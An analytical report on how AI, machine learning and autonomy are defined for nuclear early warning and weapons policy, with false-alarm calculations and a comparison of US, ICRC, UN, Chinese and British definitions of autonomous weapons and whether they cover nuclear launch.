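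How much learning from data helps depends on the task. States regularly test missiles and launch space rockets, so recordings of single launches exist, and the physics of a rocket engine is well understood. No one has a recording of a large nuclear attack. A simulated attack would reflect its designers' guesses about how many missiles an enemy would fire and from where, and a detector trained on it would depend on those guesses just as a written rule would. For software that recommends a response in a crisis, even a complete historical record would not be enough, because it would not show what would have happened if leaders had chosen differently.

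### A false-alarm calculation

Error rates matter a great deal in early warning. Suppose attacks come once a century, and a detector checks for one every minute. It gives a false alarm in one check out of a million and catches 99 per cent of attacks.

A year has about 525,600 minutes, so the detector produces about 0.53 false alarms a year, or 53 a century. Over the same century it can expect to catch 0.99 real attacks. The chance that any given alert is real is therefore

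0.99 / (0.99 + 53) ≈ 0.018

or about 2 per cent. The detector is right in almost every check, but when it does sound the alarm, it is wrong about 98 times out of 100.

The result is the same for detectors that use written rules and those that use machine learning, because it depends only on the error rates and how often attacks occur. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 happened long before modern deep learning.

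*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the case that AI could make early warning more accurate and reduce the chance of missing an attack. Missing fewer attacks would be valuable, but it would make an alert hardly any more believable. The table shows the effect of several changes to the example.

| Version of the detector | False alarms per century | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53 | 2% |
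| Catches every attack | 53 | 2% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 5.3 | 16% |
| Two detectors must agree, and their errors are unrelated | 0.00005 | Over 99.99% |
| Two detectors must agree, but the second repeats 1 in 100 of the first's false alarms | 0.53 | 65% |

Requiring two detectors to agree helps far more than any other change, which is one reason the United States wants confirmation from different types of sensor. But the benefit depends heavily on whether the detectors' errors are related. Two trained detectors might make the same mistakes because they learned from the same simulated attacks, and two rule-based ones might both fail because they received the same faulty data.

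The score a trained detector displays can also mislead people. Because real attacks are so rare, engineers may train the detector on a set of examples in which half are attacks, an approach that *Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm Rate* describes as natural. If such a detector is well calibrated, a score of 99 per cent means that the reading is 99 times more likely during an attack than at other times. But in this example, only about one minute in 53 million contains an attack, so the real probability would be about 99 in 53 million, or roughly two in a million. An officer who saw "99%" on a screen could easily mistake it for the probability of an attack. Older systems could also give false confidence, as in 1983, when the Soviet computer rated the reliability of its false warning as "highest".

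The two kinds of detector differ more in how anyone could establish their error rates. Testing alone takes a long time for both. As a rule of thumb, if a detector gives no false alarms in n independent checks, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need three million checks without a false alarm, which would take about 5.7 years at one check a minute.

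Engineers can add a calculation to the test of the heat rule. If they know how often random noise pushes each sensor above X, and whether the same noise affects both sensors, they can work out how often both will exceed X at once. The calculation covers only the causes they have thought of, and one based on sensor noise would not have predicted the training tape that caused the 1979 alarm. There is usually no practical way to do such a calculation for a large neural network, so engineers depend much more on tests.

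If a network is frozen, meaning it no longer learns, testers can run it on years of stored recordings in a much shorter time. If it keeps learning, the results apply to a version that is no longer in use. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a detector catches at least 99 per cent of attacks, testers would need to try it on about 300 attacks without a miss. No such attacks have occurred, so they would have to rely on simulations, whether the detector uses machine learning or written rules.

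### Artificial intelligence and machine learning as synonyms

SIPRI's researchers describe machine learning as only one approach within AI. Boulanin and colleagues also call it the "enabler" of recent progress in autonomy, because machines that recognise their surroundings better can do more without an operator. But autonomy does not require machine learning. Ballistic missiles have long used conventional software to steer themselves to their targets.

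Other authors use the two terms interchangeably. Simmons-Edler and colleagues begin their paper with "Artificial intelligence (AI), also called machine learning (ML)". This definition suits their purpose of separating weapons that use modern AI from older rule-based ones and regulating the risks that come from training. But they do not use it consistently, because they later write that armed forces have long used AI "in simple forms", which makes more sense if AI includes written rules.

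The Federation of American Scientists report uses "AI" for both rule-based systems and machine learning, which can mislead a reader. Its workshop summary says that AI is already part of US early warning, but that this is "classic AI", which follows programmed rules, and that the United States is probably still exploring machine learning. A background paper in the same report says that, in the context of NC3, AI "generally refers to machine-learning-based systems". A reader who applied that definition to the summary's statement about early warning could conclude that trained systems are helping to detect attacks on the United States.

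Mishra and Reiner are similarly inconsistent about expert systems. They describe these systems in one passage as deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, but in another they say the systems use machine learning to improve with experience. An expert system could fit both descriptions only if it were frozen between updates.

Even SIPRI's use of these terms is sometimes imprecise. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States might need an automated system for nuclear retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* quotes them describing it as "based on artificial intelligence". Boulanin and colleagues report the same proposal as a call for command and control based on machine learning. A system of written rules could fit the quoted description, but not the one Boulanin and colleagues give.

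## Where researchers divide automatic, automated and autonomous

Researchers disagree about when an automated machine becomes autonomous, and some doubt that there is such a point. The answer affects what every rule that mentions autonomy covers. Suppose a government wrote a simple program that fired nuclear missiles whenever an attack alarm went off. This program would not be autonomous under the definition used by the US Defense Science Board (2016), an expert committee that advises the secretary of defense, because it only follows a fixed rule. A treaty that banned "autonomous launch" would permit the program if it used the board's definition, but would prohibit it if autonomy meant carrying out a task without human input.

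### The three-step ladder

Many writers rank machines by how well they deal with changing circumstances. In the ranking that Boulanin and colleagues describe, an **automatic** machine responds to an input by following a fixed procedure. Their example is a robotic arm in a factory. If someone moved the part it was meant to pick up, the arm would grasp nothing.

An **automated** machine handles some variation by following rules. For example, an autopilot can hold an aircraft at a set height in changing winds because its rules specify how to adjust the controls when the measured height differs from the set height.

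An **autonomous** machine chooses between courses of action. A drone with orders to photograph a bridge might compare several routes, take one, and switch to another if it meets a storm.

A missile alarm that sounds whenever heat passes a threshold is automatic. If its designers added rules that raised the threshold when sunlight was likely to dazzle the sensor, it would be automated. A program that chose on its own which satellites to point at a suspicious flash, and in what order, might count as autonomous.

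The middle term, "automated", causes the most confusion. Boulanin and colleagues say in one passage that automated and autonomous machines can both cope with variation, unlike automatic ones. In another, they group automatic and automated machines together as systems that only react. The Defense Science Board uses "automated" for systems whose rules "permit no deviations", which is close to what SIPRI calls automatic. Two officials could therefore agree that early warning should be "automated but not autonomous" while one meant a simple trigger and the other meant software that constantly adjusts itself.

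Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, accepts that ranking machines as automatic, automated or autonomous can be useful for thinking about them, but reports that people have found it hard to measure where a real system falls. In the SIPRI volume that Boulanin edited in 2019, some contributors distinguished between the three terms and others used them interchangeably. He saw no need to settle the matter for the book.

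### A sharp line or a matter of degree

The Defense Science Board requires an autonomous system to work out several possible courses of action by itself and choose between them in pursuit of a goal. The system must base this choice on what it knows and understands about the world, about itself and about the circumstances it is in. A system that only follows prescriptive rules is automated, no matter how much work it does.

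This distinction helps address the board's main concern, which was whether soldiers could trust such machines. Engineers can test each rule in a machine that only follows a short list of them, but when a machine makes its own plans, they cannot list every plan in advance and need some other reason to trust it.

However, the board did not keep to its own definition. It described Amazon as packing books on a "fully autonomous line", without suggesting that the packing machines composed courses of action. In a table of what autonomous systems could do, it listed rule-based decisions as already available, but generating options and discarding the bad ones as "likely available near term". If machines could not yet generate options in 2016, few could have met the board's definition, yet the board wrote that many military and commercial systems already had autonomous capabilities. It preferred the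 word "capabilities" because it thought no machine, and no person, was autonomous in the strict sense.

The board's 2012 definition was broader. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing on the Pentagon's research plans, quotes it as describing autonomy as a capability that allows an action to be "automatic" or, within specified boundaries, "self-governing". The missile-firing program would be autonomous under that definition, but the 2016 definition would class it as automated.

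Other experts see no boundary between automated and autonomous systems. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of David Mindell, a historian of technology who wrote *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015). He regards autonomous systems as automated systems that are more complex and intelligent. On this view, the difference is one of degree, so people can agree about the extreme cases without agreeing on where autonomy begins.

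SIPRI's position is close to Mindell's, although it takes its definition from Andrew Williams, who did distinguish autonomous functions from automated ones. In 2015 Williams defined autonomous functioning as the ability of a system, platform or software to complete a task without human intervention, through behaviour that results from computer programming interacting with the outside world. The reference to programming excludes animals such as guard dogs, which can also complete a task by themselves. Williams described automated functions as largely predictable, with fixed inputs, rules and outputs.

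Boulanin and colleagues kept the first part of this definition but not the contrast. They define autonomy as "a complex form of automation" that allows a machine to carry out tasks without human intervention, using "explicit or implicit programming rules". They acknowledge that experts still dispute the boundaries. However, they do not say how complex automation has to be to count as autonomy, so a government could argue that a one-line program for firing missiles was too simple to be autonomous. SIPRI's shorter definition, the ability to execute a task without human input, avoids this problem because it does not require complexity.

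Boulanin's 2016 paper also attributes to Williams a much stricter definition, under which an autonomous system can understand "higher-level intent and direction". Williams was quoting the British defence ministry's doctrine on unmanned aircraft, and his own definition does not require a machine to understand anything.

Boulanin cites Patrik Stensson and Anders Jansson, who argue that machines cannot be autonomous by definition, because autonomy in the philosophical sense implies qualities that technology cannot have. The argument may be sound as philosophy, but this definition would not work in a treaty, because a ban on autonomous weapons would then ban nothing.

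Governments have not settled the question either. The summary of NATO's plan for using autonomous systems lists "a shared understanding and characterisation" of them among the intended outcomes. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) found that definitions of autonomous weapons still differed across a wide range of publications.

### Three separate scales

Researchers disagree partly because they use "autonomy" to mean three different things. Boulanin and colleagues, drawing on work by Paul Scharre, explain that people may judge a system's autonomy by the human's role, by how sophisticated its decision-making is, or by which functions it performs.

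The **human role** scale runs from semi-autonomous systems, which need a person to act at some stage, through supervised systems, which a person can stop, to fully autonomous systems, which run without direct oversight. These correspond roughly to having a human in, on or out of the loop. Boulanin also mentions "sliding autonomy", in which a machine moves back and forth between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous operation as its mission or surroundings change.

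The **sophistication** scale begins with reactive systems, which follow if–then rules. Deliberative systems have a model of the world, a way of scoring outcomes, and a set of possible rules that helps them search for a plan. Learning systems improve with experience.

The **functions** scale concerns which tasks, and how many, people have handed over to the machine. Some tasks are operational, such as steering or detecting faults, and others are part of the mission, such as identifying and selecting targets.

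A system can be high on one scale and low on another. A landmine needs no person to operate it once laid, and its function is to attack, but its decision-making is extremely simple. A chess program searches huge numbers of possible moves, but it only plays chess.

Consider a cruise missile that flies itself to a target chosen by people. Military planners select the target and the route, and an authorised person orders the launch. Suppose that the missile then has no radio link, so that nobody can steer it or call it back. Its computer repeatedly measures how far it has drifted from the planned route and corrects its heading by

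turn = k × distance from the route

where k is a number the designers have fixed. If k is 0.01 degrees per metre, a missile that the wind has pushed 200 metres to the left turns 2 degrees to the right. At 50 metres it turns by half a degree.

In flight, this missile is fully autonomous on the human role scale, since nobody can intervene. It is low on the sophistication scale because it only reacts. On the functions scale, it navigates by itself but does not choose its target. The Defense Science Board would presumably call it automated, and SIPRI could call its navigation autonomous. A newspaper that called it an "autonomous nuclear missile" would be right in one sense, but many readers would wrongly conclude that it picked its own targets.

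The table applies the scales to this missile and four other systems. The last is the imaginary missile-firing program.

| System | Human role once it is running | Decision-making | Function given to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile on a planned route | None | Reactive | Navigation |
| Landmine | None | Reactive | Attack |
| Fixed-threshold missile alarm | People assess the alert | Reactive | Detection |
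| Software that composes strike options | A leader chooses | Deliberative | Planning |
| Program that fires missiles when an alarm sounds | None | Reactive | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

The program that fires missiles is the most dangerous of the five systems, but it is no more sophisticated than the landmine. The only deliberative system in the table leaves the decision to a person. It is also the one the Defense Science Board would most likely call autonomous, because the board counts planning and expert advisory software as "autonomy at rest", as opposed to the "autonomy in motion" of robots and vehicles. A rule based on sophistication alone would therefore regulate the advisory system but not the program that fires missiles.

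Boulanin prefers to judge autonomy function by function, because he considers it imprecise, "if not meaningless", to treat autonomy as a general attribute of a whole system. He sorts the functions of weapon systems into five areas: mobility, looking after the machine's own condition, working with other machines or people, battlefield intelligence, and the use of force. Autonomy may raise few serious concerns in navigation but many in targeting.

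This approach is also the most useful one for nuclear command systems, although they would need a different list of functions. Boulanin wrote his list for battlefield weapons, and it has no obvious place for composing a launch order or presenting options to a president.

A drafter would also have to decide how finely to divide the functions. "Assessing an attack" could be a single function or several, such as combining sensor data, counting missiles, predicting where they will land and judging whether the warning is genuine. If a person performed only the last of these, a government could say that people assess attacks, and critics could reply that machines had produced nearly everything that person knew about the attack.

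### Autonomy without learning, and learning without autonomy

None of the three scales makes machine learning a condition of autonomy. The cruise missile corrects its course with a formula that people wrote. Conversely, a trained model may have no autonomy at all if it only gives information to a person. The two properties can occur together or separately:

| | Acts without a person once started | Only gives a person information |
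|---|---|---|
| **Built by training** | An underwater drone that avoids obstacles using a trained sonar model | A language model that translates intercepted messages for an analyst |
| **Built from written rules** | A missile that corrects its own course | A program that calculates missile flight times for an officer |

Engineers can move a system from the right-hand column to the left without changing the software that makes the judgement. Suppose a trained model examines radar data and displays "probable attack" to an officer, who decides whether to alert the command center. If engineers connected the same model's output directly to the alert line, the system would become autonomous in raising alerts. An inspector could learn how the model reached its results by examining it, but would also need to see what its output was connected to in order to know whether a person had to approve them.

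Advances in machine learning have helped machines do more without people, but that does not make learning part of the definition of autonomy. SIPRI's definition refers to "explicit or implicit programming rules", which seems to cover both rules that people write and rules that training produces. Boulanin and colleagues add that machine learning is itself a kind of automation because it involves "automatic reparameterization and partial reprogramming", so the training program does some of the work that a programmer would otherwise do. This automation takes place during development and may end long before anyone uses the system. A model produced by highly automated training could then do nothing except answer an analyst's questions.

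The sophistication scale can mislead because it places learning systems after reactive and deliberative ones, which suggests that learning is the highest form of decision-making. The learning systems on that scale improve through experience, whereas a frozen model does not improve while it is in use. A small frozen network that turns a sensor reading directly into "missile" or "no missile" works much like a reactive system, even though nobody wrote its rules. A planning program written entirely by hand can be deliberative. Whether a system was trained, whether it is still learning and whether it plans are separate questions that cannot be captured on one scale.

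### Can anyone tell which side a system is on?

The Defense Science Board's distinction is clear enough in the abstract, but it becomes difficult to apply to ordinary planning software. Suppose the cruise missile could choose its own route to the target that people had given it. Its computer has a map of enemy radars and gives each possible route a score:

score = length in km + w × km within range of a radar

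The designers choose w, which sets how strongly the missile avoids radar, and the computer picks the route with the lowest score. A northern route is 900 km long, with 60 km in radar range, and a southern route is 1,000 km long, with 10 km in range. If w is 5, the northern route scores 1,200 and the southern one 1,050, so the missile goes south. If w is 1, the scores are 960 and 1,010, so it goes north.

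This program composes routes and selects one of them to achieve a goal, so it sounds autonomous in the board's sense. But it fits the board's description of an automated system equally well, because it must add up the scores and take the lowest, and these are prescriptive rules that permit no deviations. The board probably meant to call such a program autonomous, but then following fixed rules, as all conventional software does, cannot be what makes a system merely automated.

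Someone watching the missile from outside would find it even harder to classify. Suppose there are 20 known radar sites, the radar at each is either on or off, and nothing else affects the choice of route. That gives 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible situations. The designers could run the planning program on all of them in advance and store only the resulting routes in the missile. At 100 bytes per route, they would take up about 105 megabytes, less than many phone apps.

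A missile with the list looks up the situation and follows the instruction, as a very large set of if–then rules would, without composing anything. Yet it flies exactly the same routes as the missile with the planning program. The board's distinction would therefore put two missiles that behave identically in different categories.

This trick works only for small problems. With 200 radar sites there would be about 1.6 × 10^60 situations, far too many for any list. If a missile responded well to any arrangement of the sites, observers could reasonably infer that it was working out its routes in flight, so behaviour can provide some evidence of autonomy. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) tries to assess autonomy in this way, while noting that defining it remains a problem. But observers would need to see the system in many situations and rule out a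 person guiding it over a hidden radio link, and outsiders have few opportunities to do either with nuclear forces.

The designers can classify the system more easily because they know whether they installed a planning program or a list. But even they would have trouble applying the board's requirement that an autonomous system act on its "knowledge and understanding". They might disagree about whether a map of radar sites counts as knowledge, and there is no accepted test of whether a computer understands the map.

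Trained systems are even harder to classify. If engineers trained a large network to produce routes directly, they might not know whether it had memorised suitable responses or developed something like a method of planning. Software agents built on language models are easier to classify by what they do, because they often write out several possible plans and choose one. They would meet the board's definition as ordinarily understood, even though the underlying network performs a fixed calculation at each step.

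Predictability is another possible dividing line, but it depends on who is predicting. In the British doctrine that Williams quoted, the output of an automated system is predictable to anyone who knows its rules, whereas the individual actions of an autonomous aircraft may not be. The missile's designers could work out its route if they knew which radars were on, while an enemy who did not know the value of w might guess wrongly. In the volume that Boulanin edited, Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency pointed out that a military system should be predictable to its operators but not to an enemy who could exploit this. A simple machine can also be unpredictable. If a missile chose at random between two stored routes, even its designers could not predict which one it would take.

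Engineers can measure degrees of autonomy more easily than they can find the point at which a machine becomes autonomous. Boulanin quotes the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, who wrote in 2004 that people often measure a robot's autonomy by relating how much its environment can vary to how long it runs between failures. By this measure, a delivery robot that ran for 1,000 hours between failures on a clear pavement but only two hours in snow would have less autonomy than one that ran for 1,000 hours in both. This fits Mindell's view that autonomy is a matter of degree. A buyer could use the measure to compare two robots, but a treaty's drafters would still have to decide what score made a machine autonomous.

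The human role is easier to establish for anyone with access to the system. Its designers can say whether it will carry out a particular function without human approval, regardless of whether the software uses a planning program, a stored list or a trained network. A state that had promised not to build autonomous launch systems in the Defense Science Board's sense could replace a planning program with a list of stored responses and claim to have complied. The same change would not satisfy a promise that no nuclear weapon would be launched unless a person gave the order.

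## Official definitions of autonomous weapons and whether they cover nuclear arms

Most governments that define autonomous weapons focus on who chooses the target. They usually call a weapon autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition suits a drone that searches for tanks, but planners choose nuclear targets long before a crisis. A program that fired missiles at those targets whenever an alarm went off would not select any targets itself, so it might not be an autonomous weapon under several official definitions.

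### The American directive

The best-known national definition comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it. The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of "human", but this changes little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

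The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that the American definitions depend mainly on the operator's role, not the weapon's sophistication. A weapon that follows hand-written rules can therefore qualify as easily as one with a neural network.

A weapon can be autonomous under the directive even if someone can stop it. The directive's glossary counts "operator-supervised" weapons as autonomous, which includes a ship's gun that finds and shoots down incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off. The Congressional Research Service, however, equates the directive's definition with having a human "out of the loop" and contrasts it with supervised weapons like this gun.

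The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but "all tanks of a certain model" would be too general. A missile that homes in on one chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous, even though it steers itself.

These two categories overlap, because a weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets but semi-autonomous if its owners *intend* it to attack only what an operator has selected. A drone that could select targets by itself, but whose crew had orders to choose every target, would fit both definitions. According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. A commander could reclassify such a weapon by changing the crew's orders.

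A weapon's category determines how much scrutiny it gets. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. The directive does not prohibit any kind of weapon, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

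The directive's wording may soon change. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego expressed concern about a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered an update (Gallego, 2026). The memorandum allowed 90 days for the update, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute. CSIS wants the new definition to cover the "kill chain", meaning the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This could matter a great deal for nuclear forces, where such software would be in the command system, not the missile.

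### The Red Cross and the UN expert group

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also sets a low threshold. Since 2021 it has held that autonomous weapons select and apply force to targets without human intervention. The person who activates one may know the type of target but not whom it will hit or when, according to Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* ("Who Decides to Fire?"). The same article reports that, in the ICRC's view, AI can steer a weapon without making it autonomous, provided that the operator picks the target and gives the order to fire. The ICRC regards mines as a rudimentary kind of autonomous weapon, whereas the American directive excludes them by name.

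Government experts have worked on an international definition of autonomous weapons since 2017, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2024, they provisionally agreed to define such a weapon as a system that could "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without human intervention (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The expert group's December 2025 working draft, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), uses "identify, select, and engage" instead.

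The change narrows the definition. Suppose an officer sends a missile after a particular ship, and the missile picks out that ship from others nearby and hits it. The missile fits the 2024 wording, because identifying the target was enough, but not the later wording, because the officer selected the target. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari calls the ability to select a target the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon.

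At the group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the chair told delegates to read the definition as depending on what a system "is capable of" doing, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered but not adopted wording about a weapon's purpose or primary function. Under the chair's reading, the drone whose crew chooses every target would presumably count as a lethal autonomous weapon, because it could choose targets itself. The Pentagon could still treat it as semi-autonomous.

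Delegates argued longest over a sentence that excludes weapons aimed at a "specific group of targets". The chair said this meant targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined, such as a particular formation. The wording is close to the American "specific target group". Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", which would require people to pick each target in the group (United Nations, 2026). Ireland called the exclusion a loophole, because an operator's assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates.

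An example illustrates Ireland's concern. Suppose an officer sends a drone after three mobile missile launchers, which drive off at 60 km an hour in an unknown direction. After ten minutes they could be anywhere within 10 km of their starting point, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After an hour the area is about 11,300 square kilometres, roughly the size of Qatar. The officer chose a specific group of launchers, but the drone now has to search this whole area and work out which vehicles belong to that group.

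States also disagreed about the word "lethal". South Korea proposed adding "with lethal force" or "causing death to a person" to the opening sentence. If the definition required a death, it might exclude the ship's gun, which destroys missiles. Panama objected that the law of war protects people from injury as well as death, and protects civilian objects too. The December 2025 draft dealt with this by covering a weapon even if its user only damages objects with it.

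### What states agreed in September and November 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript of their chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting for the convention's review conference. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an agency report in the Express Tribune, described the result as a text defining these weapons, agreed by nearly 130 countries.

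States therefore agreed on a definition, but only provisionally. The chair called it a "working characterization". According to a United Nations (2026) transcript of 3 September, France reminded delegates that the text was not a treaty. The next day Türkiye said for the record that it considered the definition descriptive and that future understandings could differ. It also opposed using the group's work as a basis for binding rules. The ICRC (2026) had urged states beforehand not to weaken the definition, which it considered "workable and principled".

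The review conference met in Geneva that November and ended early on Saturday the 21st. Governments gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

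The conference did not turn the September definition into law. Its president said the coming talks would clarify which weapons states could prohibit and which they could only regulate. Al Bayan notes that governments had not agreed in advance to ban any category. Because the convention works by consensus, a single government could still hold out for a narrower definition.

### High thresholds in Chinese and British policy

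China proposed a much narrower definition, with five characteristics, in a working paper for the expert group in April 2018. The weapon must be lethal, operate without human intervention or control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions or targets, and learn from its surroundings so that its abilities expand beyond human expectations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider thresholds like the last one too high.

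In the same month, Chinese diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. If the ban used the Chinese definition and required all five characteristics, it would hardly restrict China, because no commander wants a weapon that attacks regardless of its target and cannot be switched off. A drone that hunted people by itself would be exempt if it had a working off switch. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list China's Jetank, which carries swarms of drones, and its JARI-USV-A patrol vessel among AI-enabled military systems. The ban would presumably affect neither as long as their crews could recall them.

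The expert group's December 2025 draft uses two of the same characteristics to set rules for autonomous weapons rather than to define them. Under the draft, states should make sure that they can deactivate these weapons in time, and that a weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". An autonomous weapon that nobody can stop would break the first of these rules. The Chinese paper does not count a weapon as autonomous if somebody can stop it, so no rule would apply to such a weapon.

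China revised its position in 2022 by dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It wanted to ban the unacceptable ones, which had much the same five characteristics as before. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous if people could suspend them at any time and their use complied with the law of war. This clarified which weapons China wanted to keep, but the proposed ban was no broader than in 2018.

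The British defence ministry's doctrine used to require an autonomous system to understand higher-level intent. No machine of the time could do this, so ministers could say that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. In 2018, a House of Lords committee complained that this definition was out of step with those of other governments.

The British threshold may now be easier to meet. When the Ministry of Defence published its definition in 2011, no weapon could turn a loosely worded aim into a plan. Software agents built on today's language models do this routinely. Whether they "understand" the aim is debatable, but a government can no longer assume that no system meets the definition.

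The British government has since stopped relying on it. A 2022 defence policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the same functions used in the UN text. In 2024 the government declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. At the September 2026 session, the British delegate praised the balance of the chair's draft. Neither Britain nor China blocked consensus on the draft's much lower threshold, though neither has to use that wording in its own policy.

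### The objection that low thresholds cover too much

Governments with modern navies have good reason to be wary of low thresholds. A missile skimming the sea may leave a ship's crew only seconds to react, so many warships have for decades carried guns like the one described above. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite critics who say the American definition could also cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Few governments would sign a treaty that required them to give up all these weapons.

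This is a strong objection to banning everything that a broad definition covers, but a treaty could define autonomous weapons broadly and strictly limit only some of them. The directive already works this way. It counts the ship's gun as autonomous but exempts it from senior review because it is supervised, attacks objects and defends a crewed ship against an urgent threat. The directive does not exempt offensive weapons that choose their own targets.

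The expert group's draft also separates the definition from the prohibitions. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires, and those that nobody could use lawfully. Other autonomous weapons would face restrictions on their targets, where they operate and how long they stay active. A naval gun that fires only at fast objects heading for the ship could probably meet these conditions.

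Some governments still fear that a weapon on the list today will be banned later. The December draft leaves room for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", which may reassure them. But each exclusion depends on how the weapon is described, so states that wanted to keep a weapon would have a reason to describe it as defensive.

### The AI-LAWS proposal

Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticize the official definitions for a different reason. They argue that the definitions do not separate weapons that use modern AI from older ones. The American definition, for example, would cover both Israel's Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s, and a drone with a trained vision model. The Harpy searches for radar signals and crashes into their source. It selects its own targets, but its simple tracking makes it predictable. The drone with the vision model may make the same kind of attack but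 misidentify vehicles in unfamiliar terrain.

One proposal defines a category of "AI-LAWS", or AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems, by two criteria. First, the system must need machine learning to function, and this dependence must create risks specific to AI, such as drift or unpredictable escalation. Second, a capability that depends on machine learning must contribute, with some degree of autonomy, to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a person oversees the system. Systems that met both criteria would get extra scrutiny but would not be banned automatically.

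The second criterion is much broader than "select and engage". The proposal's examples include Project Maven, an American system for targeting and decision support, and Defense Llama, a language model for military planning. Neither is a weapon in the ordinary sense, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues include such systems because their advice can shape a lethal decision even if the systems do not carry it out.

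The proposal describes its criteria as based on behaviour, but the first also depends on how engineers built the system. If a hand-written program and a trained model behaved identically, only the trained model could qualify. The proposal therefore leaves the same gap as other definitions based on technique.

Their claim that existing texts ignore the difference is also a little too strong. The expert group's draft mentions machine learning and biased datasets, though only in its safeguards, not in its definition. Several delegations preferred a definition without such terms. Nigeria, for instance, praised the definition for being "technologically neutral".

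### Do these texts reach nuclear weapons?

The expert group's text almost certainly does not cover nuclear arms. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the convention the group works under, the CCW, covers conventional weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The December 2025 draft opened with the words "Within the scope of the application of the CCW", in brackets to show that states had not settled them. The limit to conventional weapons comes from the convention's title and preamble, while its article on scope specifies only the kinds of armed conflict in which it applies.

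This creates a problem for dual-capable weapons, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Suppose an uncrewed submarine could hunt ships with either conventional or nuclear torpedoes. The future rules might apply to it when it carried conventional torpedoes, but a state could argue that they stopped applying once it carried nuclear ones.

Directive 3000.09 has no such limit. Its exclusions include mines, unguided munitions, cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system, but not nuclear weapons. An autonomous nuclear weapon would therefore need approval like any other autonomous weapon, unless a separate policy prohibited it.

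It is less clear whether the launch program described at the start of this section would count as autonomous. The directive defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". If the program always fired at the same list, people would have identified all the targets. If it chose between three lists according to where the attack came from, it would arguably identify a specific group of targets, and so select them. This small change could therefore make the program count as autonomous, although both versions would start a nuclear war without human approval.

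A bill in the US Congress had the same problem. In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which did not become law. It would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapons system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for such a launch, without meaningful human control. Its definition of an autonomous weapons system copied the Pentagon's wording about selecting and engaging targets and, despite the bill's title, did not mention AI.

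The bill would therefore have covered a system with hand-written rules. Its definition of human control also included control at the time of use, a test the launch program would clearly fail. But the test applied only to autonomous weapons systems, and a government lawyer could argue that a program with a fixed list of targets was not one. The sponsors surely meant to prohibit such a program, and they could have removed the doubt by banning any nuclear launch that a person had not ordered.

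The table shows how the definitions apply to the ship's gun and two nuclear systems. The first, the launch program, uses written rules and a fixed list of targets. The second, the advisory model, is a language model that recommends nuclear strikes to a leader, who decides.

| Definition | Ship's gun with a sailor supervising | Nuclear launch program | Nuclear advisory model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Covered, but exempt from senior review | Probably not covered | Not covered |
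| ICRC | Covered | Open to argument: the machine decides when to strike but not what | Not covered |
| UN expert group, 2026 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| China, 2018 | Not covered, because the sailor can stop it | Not covered, because it does not learn | Not covered |
| United Kingdom, 2011 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered as a weapon |
| 2023 US bill | Covered by the definition but not prohibited | Open to argument | Not covered |
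| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Covered only if it needs machine learning | Not covered | Covered if it has some autonomy |

None of the seven definitions clearly covers the launch program, where the danger comes from a machine deciding that a nuclear attack should happen at all.

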